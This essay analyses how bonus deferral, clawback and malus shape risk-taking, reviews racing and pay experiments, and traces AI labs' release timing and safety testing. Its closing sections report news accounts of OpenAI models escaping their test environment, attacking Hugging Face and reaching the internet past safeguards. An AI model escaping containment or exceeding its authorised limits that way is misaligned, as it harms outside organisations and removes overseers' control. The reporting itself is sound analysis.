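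The extra cost to the owners is small if they pay close to the best date, but it grows quickly as the payment moves further from it. In this example, getting the same care from her costs them 3% more if they pay after five years, 36% more after eight and 79% more after ten.

A longer legal minimum might not make managers more careful. Even if the bonus stayed the same size, a manager would face a better test but value the reward less, and these effects could offset each other. Owners also write the contract, so after the law changes they can choose a different bonus, salary and level of care.

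### When a legal minimum works and when it backfires

A modest minimum deferral period works most reliably when the manager has good offers elsewhere. Her employer must then match the total value of those offers. It can't get more care simply by raising a bonus paid at the same date, so it has to make the same pay depend on a longer period without a disaster. Suppose the employer would defer pay for two years to get loose risk control and three years to get tight control. A legal minimum of three years makes loose control more expensive and leaves the cost of tight control unchanged, so the employer has a reason to choose tight control.

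If the manager has no good outside offers, the employer can buy more care with a larger bonus instead of a later one. Suppose the law requires a wait of eight years instead of four, which adds 36% to the cost of incentives in the example above. If loose control takes $1 million in incentive pay and tight control takes $2 million, the law adds $360,000 to the cost of loose control and $720,000 to that of tight control. Some employers will therefore settle for less care. With other assumptions about how fast evidence arrives, a small increase in the minimum wait could help, but the regulator would need to know which assumptions are right.

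Hoffmann and colleagues find that very long deferral of bonuses always leads managers to take less care, whatever their outside offers. Strong incentives for care require large bonuses, and as the delay grows, the cost of deferring them eventually outweighs every other effect.

Employers can also get around a deferral rule by shifting pay into salary. When a long minimum deferral period makes a bonus less attractive, a manager with good outside offers needs compensation, and the cheapest form is a higher salary that she keeps whatever happens. A rise in fixed pay after a new deferral rule is therefore a sign that the period may be too long. Requiring clawback of bonuses as well changes nothing in this model, because the owners already make the deferred bonus conditional on survival. A clawback that also covers salary can work if the manager's outside offers are good enough, because the employer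 can then no longer meet the rules while paying for loose control.

*Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2015) combines deferral with the multitask problem. In its model, an agent brings in deals and checks them for risk. The employer sees the deals at once, but the risk shows only over time. An employer that badly wants deals may pay for them immediately. If the law makes it wait, it may as well pay only if no disaster has happened in the meantime, so the reward for deals also rewards diligence in checking them. But where rewards for deals are weak, a compulsory delay can reduce diligence.

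If launches are like deals, deferral would help most at a lab that pays large bonuses for launches. Deferral is more likely to fail where the lab has already assigned testing to separate staff, as Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend. A single deferral period for everyone from engineers to the chief executive would probably suit some of them badly.

### How large a clawback has to be

These models are about how to design a whole contract. A simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much pay must be at risk to deter one early launch.

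Shipping a model a month early is worth $100,000 to a manager and raises the chance of a serious incident by 3 percentage points. If there is an incident, the company enforces its clawback half the time. The loss would come later, so she counts each dollar of it as 80 cents. For every dollar at risk, shipping early costs her an average of 0.03 × 0.5 × 0.8 dollars, or 1.2 cents. To make her wait, the pay at risk must exceed

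$100,000 / (0.03 × 0.5 × 0.8) = about $8.3 million.

If the company were certain to enforce the clawback, $4.2 million would be enough to offset the $100,000 temptation. A $1 million clawback enforced half the time would cost her only $12,000 on average, so most of the temptation would remain.

| Added chance of an incident | Always enforced | Enforced half the time | Enforced one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
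| 3 percentage points | $4.2 million | $8.3 million | $42 million |
| 1 percentage point | $12.5 million | $25 million | $125 million |
| 0.1 percentage points | $125 million | $250 million | $1.25 billion |

This calculation leaves out how serious the incident would be. Cutting a test might add only 0.1 percentage points to the chance of an incident, but that matters a great deal if the incident would kill thousands of people. The manager's expected penalty would barely rise, because a company can't take back more than it has paid her. Deferral can increase the amount she could lose by letting several years of bonuses build up, but she will discount the later ones more heavily.

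Hoffmann and colleagues concentrate on malus because clawback is hard to enforce. In their model, the manager is impatient and has already spent whatever she has received. Shares that she can't sell need no enforcement because their price falls after an accident, although it also rises after a successful launch.

A company can put much less pay at risk if it penalizes the shortcut rather than the accident. Suppose shipping early means skipping a required test, and an audit discovers this half the time, whether or not anything goes wrong. The 3% then drops out of the calculation, and the pay at risk need only exceed $100,000 / (0.5 × 0.8) = $250,000. This is one thirty-third of the $8.3 million, and many senior employees could have that much at stake.

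A second argument for punishing the shortcut is that bankers who expect to lose pay after any bad result may become too cautious, as Tanaka and Thanassoulis warn in Bank Underground's *Will Pay Clawback Tame Damaging Risk-Taking In The City?*. They recommend a transparent procedure that holds people liable for failures of risk management. But auditors can miss a badly designed test, and staff who know what the auditors check may focus on that and neglect the rest, which is a milder form of the multitask problem.

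### When the board wants speed

A board may want cautious staff but still hesitate to defer their pay. *Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) models firms that can't tell in advance which applicants are most productive. Large performance bonuses attract the most productive applicants, who expect to earn the most from them. Firms competing for talent therefore raise bonuses above the level that is best for society, and staff neglect work that is harder to measure, such as risk management. Each firm would like to use more deferred pay and clawbacks, but risks losing talented staff to rivals if it does so alone.

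A legal minimum for the whole industry could solve that problem. Hoffmann and colleagues find that moderate deferral works best when firms compete for staff. They note, as a complication, that a rule covering rival employers also makes the manager's outside offers less attractive.

Such rules do not make a board want its executives to be cautious. Directors who expect a large gain from preempting rivals will look for a contract that rewards it within legal limits. Thanassoulis and Tanaka show how owners can do this even when a clawback is compulsory. Suppose that a safe plan would make a company worth $100 million and a risky one would make it worth $110 million, but the risky plan fails 20% of the time and the executive then loses all his pay. If he receives 1% of the company's value, the safe plan earns him $1 million and the risky one earns him 0.8 × $1.1 million = $880,000 on average,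 so he chooses the safe plan. The owners can instead give him 10% of any value above $90 million, which works like a share option. The safe plan still earns him $1 million, but the risky one earns him 0.8 × $2 million = $1.6 million on average, so he chooses the risky plan.

The clawback is still in his contract but doesn't affect his choice. Thanassoulis and Tanaka conclude that a regulator would also have to limit the curvature of pay, meaning how much faster it rises at high company values than at low ones. Making pay less sensitive to the company's value at every level would not be enough.

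Tanaka and Thanassoulis (2017) distinguish two reasons for intervening in pay. If managers take risks that shareholders don't want, giving shareholders more say over pay is enough. If shareholders' interests diverge from society's, there is a case for compulsory clawback, but this is also when shareholders will try hardest to get round the rule. A lab's board could avoid clawback even more simply by approving a schedule with less testing. A clawback for skipped tests would never apply to a manager who followed that schedule, because she wouldn't have skipped any.

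## Controlled experiments on racing and on delayed rewards

Researchers have tested some of these predictions by paying volunteers to make decisions under rules that the researchers control.

### An AI race for a two-pound prize

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and had them play in pairs as heads of rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Choosing Unsafe also earned more immediately. If both players chose it, they earned 2 units each, compared with 1 each if both chose Safe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 units and the other earned 0.6.

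The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so it ran for nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback for choosing Unsafe, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk of a setback, set at 10% in one group, 60% in another and 90% in a third. A winner who had chosen it half the time faced half the maximum risk for their group.

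The rules make it very profitable to get slightly ahead of a cautious rival. In a nine-round race, a player who always chooses Safe against a rival who does the same earns 9 units plus half the prize, for a total of 59. A single Unsafe choice would win that player the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, even in the 90% group, raising expected earnings to 99. The table shows expected earnings per player for a nine-round race, calculated from the rules, next to what players actually did from the second round on.

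| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe choice against an always-Safe rival | Actual share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data, so they could not choose hypotheses to fit the results. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk to predict Unsafe choices. To measure that appetite, they had each player pick one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin toss for 2 or 70.

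Both predictions failed. Players chose Unsafe equally often in the 60% and 90% groups, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they raced. The payoffs in the table may explain the first result, since raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% makes the outcome much worse when both players race at full speed but hardly changes the reward for getting slightly ahead.

The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that players were not behaving as their original model predicted. This group chose Unsafe more often, and in a simple comparison the difference is statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce one so large. But the three groups played in different months and differed in more than the rules. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. When Fernández Domingos and Han analyzed 2,888 decisions by 338 players and controlled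 for nationality, age, sex and willingness to take risks, the difference between the 10% group and the others was no longer significant. At a maximum risk of 10%, racing also did not hurt the pair, since two players who always chose Unsafe did slightly better than two who always chose Safe.

### Copying a rival and catching up

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. Results found this way need to be confirmed in a new experiment, because researchers who check enough patterns will usually find one by chance.

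The clearest pattern was that players tended to choose Unsafe just after their opponent had. In the fullest analyses, the coefficient is about 0.6, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. In the preregistered type of analysis, which allows some pairs to be more aggressive than others throughout, the coefficient is only 0.28, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. This smaller coefficient falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

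Some of this pattern may arise without copying. Suppose Anna plays Unsafe in almost every round whatever happens, and Ben responds by doing the same. Anna's Unsafe choices will then tend to come after Ben's, although she is not reacting to him. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating the coefficient as the effect of one player's move on the next. But Ben is still reacting to Anna in this example, so probably at least some of the pattern comes from players responding to each other.

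The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had just chosen Safe, being one step behind would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. This effect is barely significant, and only when the analysis includes each player's first choice. But players who had just chosen Unsafe were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again if they were further ahead.

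The researchers also built a simulation in which successful strategies spread through a population. Some simulated players always make the same choice, while others copy their opponent's last move. The simulation roughly reproduces the differences between the three groups, but the researchers chose its strategies after seeing how people had played, and it fits best when payoffs have very little influence on which strategies spread. It therefore illustrates how copying could keep a race going but does little to test whether this happens.

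Every player in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show how much having one increased the risks they took. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk. They resemble the lawsuits and lost customers that a lab might suffer after an accident, but most of the harm from a serious AI accident would fall on outsiders. Selfish players would presumably take more risks if the harm fell on someone else, while players who cared about hurting strangers might take fewer.

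### Bonuses that depend on beating other people

Harris, Tanaka and Soane tested the effect of competition more directly in a Bank of England experiment published in 2020. The 253 participants chose investments, and they took greater risks when their bonus depended on outperforming their peers than when it depended only on their own results. The journalist Huw Jones reported that the participants were university students. They competed over returns rather than to finish first, but the experiment is better evidence than the AI race that competition itself makes people take risks.

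The experiment also tested two restrictions on pay, malus and a cap on bonuses. Both reduced risk-taking when the bonus depended only on a participant's own results, but were much less effective when it depended on beating others. Participants took less risk if they received a bonus only when their whole team avoided a loss.

An earlier experiment by Harris, Mercieca and colleagues (2019), *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?*, shows in more detail how the restrictions work and what drawbacks they can have. Participants chose between six investments on behalf of an imaginary bank and were randomly assigned to one of three pay schemes. The first group received a bonus proportional to any profit, with no penalty for losses. The second had the same bonus up to a maximum. The third lost the bonus if the investment failed in the following period of the game.

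The capped and malus groups were less likely than the first group to choose high-risk investments. In a later task, participants received a bonus only if their investment beat a high target. All three groups then took more risk, and the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. A participant who expects to miss the target with a safe investment has no bonus to lose by gambling, even under malus. Thanassoulis and Tanaka's formal model predicts the same problem when pay rises steeply at high company values.

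This matters for labs because a bonus for launching by a certain date is also a target. If a safe schedule would miss the date, staff who followed it would get no bonus anyway, so threatening to cancel the bonus couldn't make that schedule more attractive.

To measure effort, the researchers let participants do tedious arithmetic, with each correct answer revealing another possible investment. In the capped group, 19% didn't attempt any calculations, compared with 9% of the proportional bonus group and 7% of the malus group. The poster *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choices* reports an average of 8.8 attempts under the cap, 11.5 under the proportional bonus and 10.3 under malus. The difference between malus and the proportional bonus was not significant. A cap reduces the most a person can earn by finding a better investment, while malus leaves that reward in place for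 anyone whose choice turns out well. Harris and colleagues point out that a cap could therefore make a bank riskier if its staff stopped looking carefully at projects.

Neither of these Bank of England experiments tested clawback.

### Loan officers who had to wait for their pay

Students choosing imaginary investments may behave differently from professionals doing their usual work. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2015) reports an experiment with commercial bank loan officers. Their job resembles testing a model before release in that careful checking takes effort an employer can't easily see, and mistakes come to light only later.

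The 206 officers worked for banks in India and typically had ten years' experience. They assessed real loan applications from the past, without knowing what had happened to the loans. In each session, an officer saw six applications. Four came from borrowers who had kept up their payments and one from a borrower who had defaulted, while the lender had rejected the sixth. Chance decided which scheme the officer worked under. The schemes paid these amounts in rupees for each decision:

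| Pay scheme | Approving a loan that performs | Approving a loan that defaults | Declining a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Strong incentives | 50 | −100 | 0 |
| Payment for volume | 20 | 20 | 0 |

A loan officer who cared only about money would approve a loan under the baseline scheme if it was more than 50% likely to perform. With strong incentives, the threshold would be 67%. Under the volume scheme, the same officer would approve every application without reading it.

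Cole and colleagues found that paying for volume raised approvals by about 8 percentage points, from 71% under the baseline, and lowered the average profit on approved loans. Officers still didn't approve everything, perhaps because they cared about their reputations or careers. Strong incentives, by contrast, made officers 11 percentage points less likely to approve a loan that had gone on to default. Profit per approved loan rose by between $149 and $176, or about 3% of a typical loan, with only a small drop in total approvals.

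Paying officers for volume also led them to give loans better risk ratings than officers on the baseline scheme gave the same loans, although the ratings didn't affect their pay. They may have read less of each file and missed bad signs, or wanted ratings that justified their approvals. Cole and colleagues also consider wishful thinking. A bank that relied on these ratings could have approved worse loans while believing they were safer. If a launch bonus has a similar effect on people who assess models, a lab's leaders may be unable to detect the problem by reading the assessments.

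### Two kinds of delay

In some sessions, officers received their bonus three months later. Cole and colleagues measured effort by giving them an allowance and charging 3 rupees for each extra section of an application they read. The delay reduced effort by 5% to 14%, and its effect was larger under strong incentives. Compared with officers who received the baseline bonus immediately, those with strong incentives bought about 1.2 more sections when paid immediately and about 0.5 fewer when paid three months later.

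This experiment shows the drawback of deferring a bonus but not the main benefit, which is having time to find out who was careful. The researchers already knew how every loan had turned out, so they learned nothing by waiting three months. The delay only made the bonus less attractive, and they did not increase it to compensate.

Loan officers whom the bank paid by volume approved about as many loans when their bonus was delayed, but the loans they chose were more profitable. This evidence is only suggestive, but it agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' prediction that deferring pay helps most where an employer rewards deals heavily.

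Delay had a different purpose in *Deferred pay* (Sheedy, Zhang and Liao, 2023). Students and finance professionals worked for an imaginary financial firm, where they had to complete as many transactions as possible while following its rules on risk. They competed for rewards, so breaking the rules could help them win. The firm used the delay to look for violations, and people who had broken the rules could lose their deferred pay (Radical Compliance, *Study*, 2022). Longer delays reduced misconduct in the experiment.

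Participants could choose between a bonus paid at once and a larger one paid later, and the more productive people tended to choose the later one. Sheedy and colleagues argue that people who can win honestly have little to fear from closer scrutiny, and may prefer not to compete with people who cheat. This is encouraging for a lab that worries that deferring pay will drive away its best staff, as Bénabou and Tirole's model predicts. But the deferred bonus attracted people partly because it was larger. And when people choose their own contracts, some of the good behaviour under deferral may occur because people who were already more likely to behave well chose it.

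The two results are compatible. Officers worked less hard when their rewards were delayed for no purpose, while participants in Sheedy and colleagues' experiment broke fewer rules when the firm used the delay to check on them. Deferring a launch bonus for three years would therefore probably do little for safety unless someone used that time to check whether the tests had been sound.

### Money that staff can lose

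Cole and colleagues also tested something close to clawback. Officers normally couldn't lose their own money in a session, which limited how much a 100-rupee penalty could hurt them. In 163 sessions, officers instead started with 200 rupees, enough to cover the worst possible result, and would forfeit this money if they approved bad loans.

Officers seemed to check applications more thoroughly and approved about 3 percentage points fewer loans, but neither difference was statistically significant. The effect on profit was modest too. Because the researchers tested this scheme in relatively few sessions, they could easily have missed a moderate effect. They also took the money automatically, so the experiment shows at most how clawback might work if it were always enforced.

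Differences between officers were larger than the effect of any pay scheme. An officer at the 75th percentile of thoroughness read about 45% more sections than one at the 25th, while strong incentives increased reading by 23% over the baseline. Older officers read somewhat less, which Cole and colleagues interpret as a sign that younger officers were thinking of their careers. A lab may therefore improve its testing at least as much by choosing careful testers, and promoting them for being careful, as by changing their bonuses.

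### Larger stakes and decisions made by groups

The loan officers' bonuses averaged about one and a half times their hourly wage, and players in the AI race could earn a bonus of at most £5. Harris and colleagues caution against drawing direct conclusions about real pay rules from investment games with such small sums. Larger sums might not simply magnify the results, because an employee with millions of dollars in shares has more reason to hurry a launch than any of these volunteers had, but also more to lose from an accident and more reason to think the decision through.

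The officers' dislike of waiting may not apply to lab researchers either. The officers may have disliked a three-month delay because they needed the money or feared it might never arrive. A well-paid researcher could probably wait three months without much trouble. But a lab would defer rewards for years, and its shares might lose much of their value in that time.

Companies also make decisions differently from individuals. In the AI race experiment, one person controlled each company, but a release at a lab needs the agreement of several people, some of whom have no bonus that depends on it. Lawyers may object to a risk that an engineer would accept. But a group can also convince itself that a shortened test is good enough when each member alone would have hesitated. None of these experiments shows which effect is stronger.

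The experiments also leave out the pressure of an approaching date. Players in the AI race chose how fast to develop but never had to decide whether a product was ready, and the loan officers gained nothing by finishing before a competitor. A more realistic test would give teams a product with hidden flaws, let them choose when to release it, and randomly vary whether a rival was close to releasing or a payday was near.

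## The record of releases, rushed and delayed

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, remained the most capable language model for almost a year. No model since has kept the lead for as long as 100 days. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, into one score per model. By this score, the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader kept it for about seven weeks.

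The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* notes that these figures could mean either that competition became much fiercer or that GPT-4 was so unusual that rivals needed a year to match it. The figures also exaggerate how often one lab overtakes another, because Epoch AI counts any rise in the top score, even if it is within the margin of error or the new leader comes from the same lab as the old one. GPT-5 lost the lead after 61 days to OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, which scored 150.5 against 150.0. By the same scores, four of the six changes of leader between GPT-5's launch in August 2025 and April 2026 replaced one OpenAI model with another.

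### Launches that coincide

The table lists the main models that OpenAI and Anthropic released over ten months, using Epoch AI's dates. It leaves out smaller versions and variants.

| OpenAI | Days since the last | Anthropic | Days since the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | – | Claude Opus 4.1, 5 August 2025 | – |
| GPT-5.1, 13 November | 98 | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November | 111 |
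| GPT-5.2, 11 December | 28 | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | 56 | Claude Opus 4.7, 16 April | 70 |
| GPT-5.4, 5 March | 28 | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May | 42 |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April | 49 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 12 |

Anthropic released models at shorter and shorter intervals, but the improvement from one to the next could be small. Claude Opus 4.7 scored less than one point above Claude Opus 4.6. A lab that splits the same progress into more releases will look faster even though it isn't developing anything sooner.

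Anthropic and OpenAI each launched a model on 5 February 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to 9to5Mac, and OpenAI began giving selected customers GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to Agence France-Presse. The close timing alone does not show that one lab was reacting to the other.

A match like the one in February could easily happen by chance. If each lab had picked its six dates at random from the 221 weekdays in the period, the probability of at least one shared date would be about 15%. But all six of OpenAI's launches fell on a Thursday, and so did three of Anthropic's. If the dates are picked at random but the weekdays stay the same, the probability rises to about 36%.

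Competition can also make launches coincide without making either one earlier. A lab might hold back a finished model until a rival's launch day to take some of the attention, which would give its testers more time. Determining whether a lab hurried requires knowing what happened inside it before the launch.

### How long testers get

Labs announce launch dates but rarely say how long they tested a model. The best-known figures come from the *Financial Times*, which reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had allowed six months of testing for GPT-4 but was giving testers only days with its latest models. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The word "reckless" in the title of City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* comes from an unnamed tester's comment on the change. Other outlets repeated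 the story, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), but they add no independent evidence because they all cite the same report.

OpenAI answered that it still prioritized safety, through automated tools and tests of near-final models. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed the newsletter to the company's updated Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did not say in either answer how many days testers had.

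The two figures may not measure the same thing. Testers had to invent many of their methods for GPT-4, and later teams could reuse or automate them. Labs also test earlier snapshots of a model before a near-final version exists. According to Epoch AI's table, OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so people could study some version of it for almost four months. The *Financial Times* reported that some testers had less than a week to check it before the planned launch. Both could be true if those testers were checking the version that OpenAI meant to release.

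Some dangers take longer than a week to find, even with automated tests. A person who had worked on GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. Automated tests can quickly check for known dangers, but they are less likely to find one that nobody expected.

OpenAI could test GPT-4 for six months and still lead for almost a year after launching it. If the pace since 2024 continued, the lead would change three or four times while a lab tested a new model for six months. Long testing is therefore a much greater competitive disadvantage than it was for GPT-4, although the *Financial Times* report does not establish how much of the cut in testing time was due to that disadvantage.

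### Late and missing system cards

Several labs launched models in 2025 before publishing a system card, or without publishing one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, describing the first version as experimental, and published its card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a card and told TechCrunch that the model was not at the frontier. Epoch AI's scores support that description, since GPT-4.1 scored 137.5, below the 141.4 that OpenAI's o3-mini had reached in January. That reason did not apply to Grok 4, from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which scored 147.1, level with o3. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its card in August.

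A late card doesn't prove that the lab skipped tests, because the lab may have finished them and still been writing up the results. But until the card appeared, customers were using the model and outsiders couldn't check what the lab had done. If hurry affects publication before it affects testing, late cards are an early sign of it. They could equally mean that the lab doesn't care much about publishing.

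### GPT-4o and Google's conference

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI's executives had wanted to launch before Google's event, which would make this a case of preemption.

In *The Washington Post*'s *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* (2024), unnamed employees said that managers had pressed the safety team to finish a new set of tests before the launch, and that the team had about a week. One employee said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. An unnamed member of the preparedness team said that the team finished the tests but that the schedule was too tight. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners and acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

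Nobody in these accounts claims that OpenAI skipped the tests or that the team had plenty of time. The accounts are also consistent with the months of outside red-teaming that OpenAI reported, because the outside testers used earlier snapshots of the model, and the compressed week concerned the company's own tests of dangerous capabilities.

No internal schedule is public, however, so it is impossible to tell how long the GPT-4o tests would have taken without Google's conference. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems and resigned that week, is the closest to a named witness. He wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", but he was describing the company's priorities over several years and did not mention the tests.

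In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. The company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, acknowledges that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because its measured results were good and users in a trial liked it. The account does not cite a deadline as a cause, and the failure looks more like an example of the multitask problem.

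### "Code red" and GPT-5.2

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. It scored 153.4 on Epoch AI's index, while OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.1, scored 149.8. Two weeks later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the competition by declaring a "code red" in a memo to staff, according to *The Wall Street Journal* and The Information. He told them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and to delay other projects, including advertising and shopping tools.

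OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. *The Verge* had reported, citing people familiar with the plans, that OpenAI had planned to release it later in the month but moved it forward because of Google. *The Wall Street Journal* reported, also from unnamed sources, that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model.

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, gave reporters a different explanation. She said that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason for its timing, and that the company had been working on GPT-5.2 for many months. She spoke on the record, unlike the sources for the reports that the release was moved up, but she had an interest in denying that Google had hurried the company. The many months of work also don't rule out that OpenAI cut the last two weeks from the schedule.

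GPT-5.2 is the clearest reported case of competition from a rival changing a launch date, because the reports give an original plan to compare with the outcome. The launch was probably moved up by a few weeks at most. The case is weaker evidence about safety, because the employees reportedly wanted to make the model better, which could mean more accurate or more useful, and OpenAI published a system card with the launch. The gain in rank was small, since GPT-5.2 scored 153.8, only 0.3 points above Gemini 3 Pro.

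Labs can react to rumours about a rival as well as to its launches. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* describes how OpenAI researchers set an unreleased model to work on a famous mathematical problem in 2026 after seeing online rumours that Anthropic had already solved it. This was a race for research results and prestige and involved no release date, but its trigger is unusually clear.

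### The warnings at OpenAI in 2026

In September 2026 *The New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had written to executives months earlier, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the syndicated version, DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, executives told them the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. Some of the company's models later broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other organisations.

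Some parts of this story are better supported than others. Reporters saw the employees' messages, so the warnings are documented. The newspaper paraphrases the executives' answer rather than quoting it. The statement that OpenAI added no security measures in response comes from the two employees, whom the newspaper does not name because the company had not authorised them to speak. They also said that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, which the company had dismissed or acted on too slowly.

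Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, said the company took security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them and had slowed some development. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security. DT Next does not report him denying the exchange between staff and executives. The newspaper disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, which gives readers some reason for caution, but the messages are still real.

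The article names several outside critics, none of whom claims to have seen the exchange. Joshua Saxe, of the security company Abundant Security, said that OpenAI had focused more on beating competitors than on protecting its systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project, blamed poor security and careless training, and said other labs were not much better. Saxe's remark is the article's only direct link between the security failures and competition. The executives wanted to keep to a release date, but that date could have been set because of a rival, a financial plan or a promise to customers.

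In this 2026 case, employees feared that the testing itself was unsafe, whereas with GPT-4o they feared that testers had too little time to keep a dangerous product from reaching the public. Delaying the 2026 launch would have helped only if OpenAI staff had used the time to improve the monitoring and other controls on the tests.

### Rivals in written policy

Anonymous accounts of deadlines can be disputed, but two labs have made competition a factor in their own rules. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its requirements after a rival releases a dangerous model. OpenAI has to announce any such change, so the public should find out if it ever uses the clause.

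Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The third version, in February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to *The end of voluntary pauses*, in the newsletter Transformer, Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the reasons in an interview with *TIME*. He said that stopping would not help anyone if competitors kept going, and that promises by one company alone made little sense when AI was advancing so quickly. He denied that the company had given in to commercial pressure.

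Gan's finding that one lab achieves little by slowing down alone gives Kaplan's argument some theoretical support. But a company that wanted to keep selling would give the same reason, and the interview isn't enough to establish which motive applies. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about credible commitments by one firm. A pledge that depends on having a lead is less credible to rivals than an unconditional one.

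The condition would rarely have been met. By Epoch AI's scores, no generally available Anthropic model had a clear lead between August 2025 and June 2026. Labs with unreleased models may be further ahead than these scores suggest. But a rule that permits a pause only when a lab has a comfortable lead will rarely require one while the typical lead lasts seven weeks.

These documents show that competition affects how labs decide on safeguards and pauses, but not that it made any particular model come out sooner. A lab could have both policies and still launch every model on the date it would have chosen without rivals.

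Many outside experts also regard competition as dangerous. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists in late 2025, asking them to rate 24 risks over the next five years. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and may revise their answers. Competitive dynamics scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest score. On average, participants put the chance of a catastrophe from competition at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) if organisations took no new precautions, and below 10% if they took practical ones. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion.

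Saeri and colleagues say their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The definition participants received, which covered states as well as companies, already assumed that competition increases the risk that developers release unsafe systems. Participants were therefore estimating how bad the consequences of a race would be, and their answers can't confirm that a race makes labs release models earlier.

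### Models that labs held back

Labs sometimes give up a first-mover advantage by holding a model back. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude by the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT existed. It explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had used the model for safety research first, and began to release it once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. The case also supports the economists' view of rivalry, because Anthropic stopped holding Claude back after other labs had released their own models.

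In July 2025 Altman postponed an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, a few days before its planned launch. He said that OpenAI needed more time for safety tests and that a company can't take such a model back. OpenAI released it on 5 August. OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive. Moonshot, a Chinese lab, released a competing open-weight model called Kimi K2 the same weekend that Altman announced the delay, and OpenAI might have wanted to improve its own before anyone compared them. The two models scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index, with 140.6 for OpenAI's and 140.4 for Moonshot's.

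The largest pauses came in the second half of 2026. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. In August, it paused RL training for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra*, kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. Despite these pauses, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after that run resumed, two days after Anthropic's launch.

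The next pause did affect a release. In September new safeguards failed to stop OpenAI's latest model from reaching the internet, and a review of earlier activity found more unnoticed cases. DT Next reports that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and then announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests and that OpenAI had planned to release it in October. This is the strongest case of restraint in this record, because OpenAI gave up the planned launch of a trained model despite strong competition.

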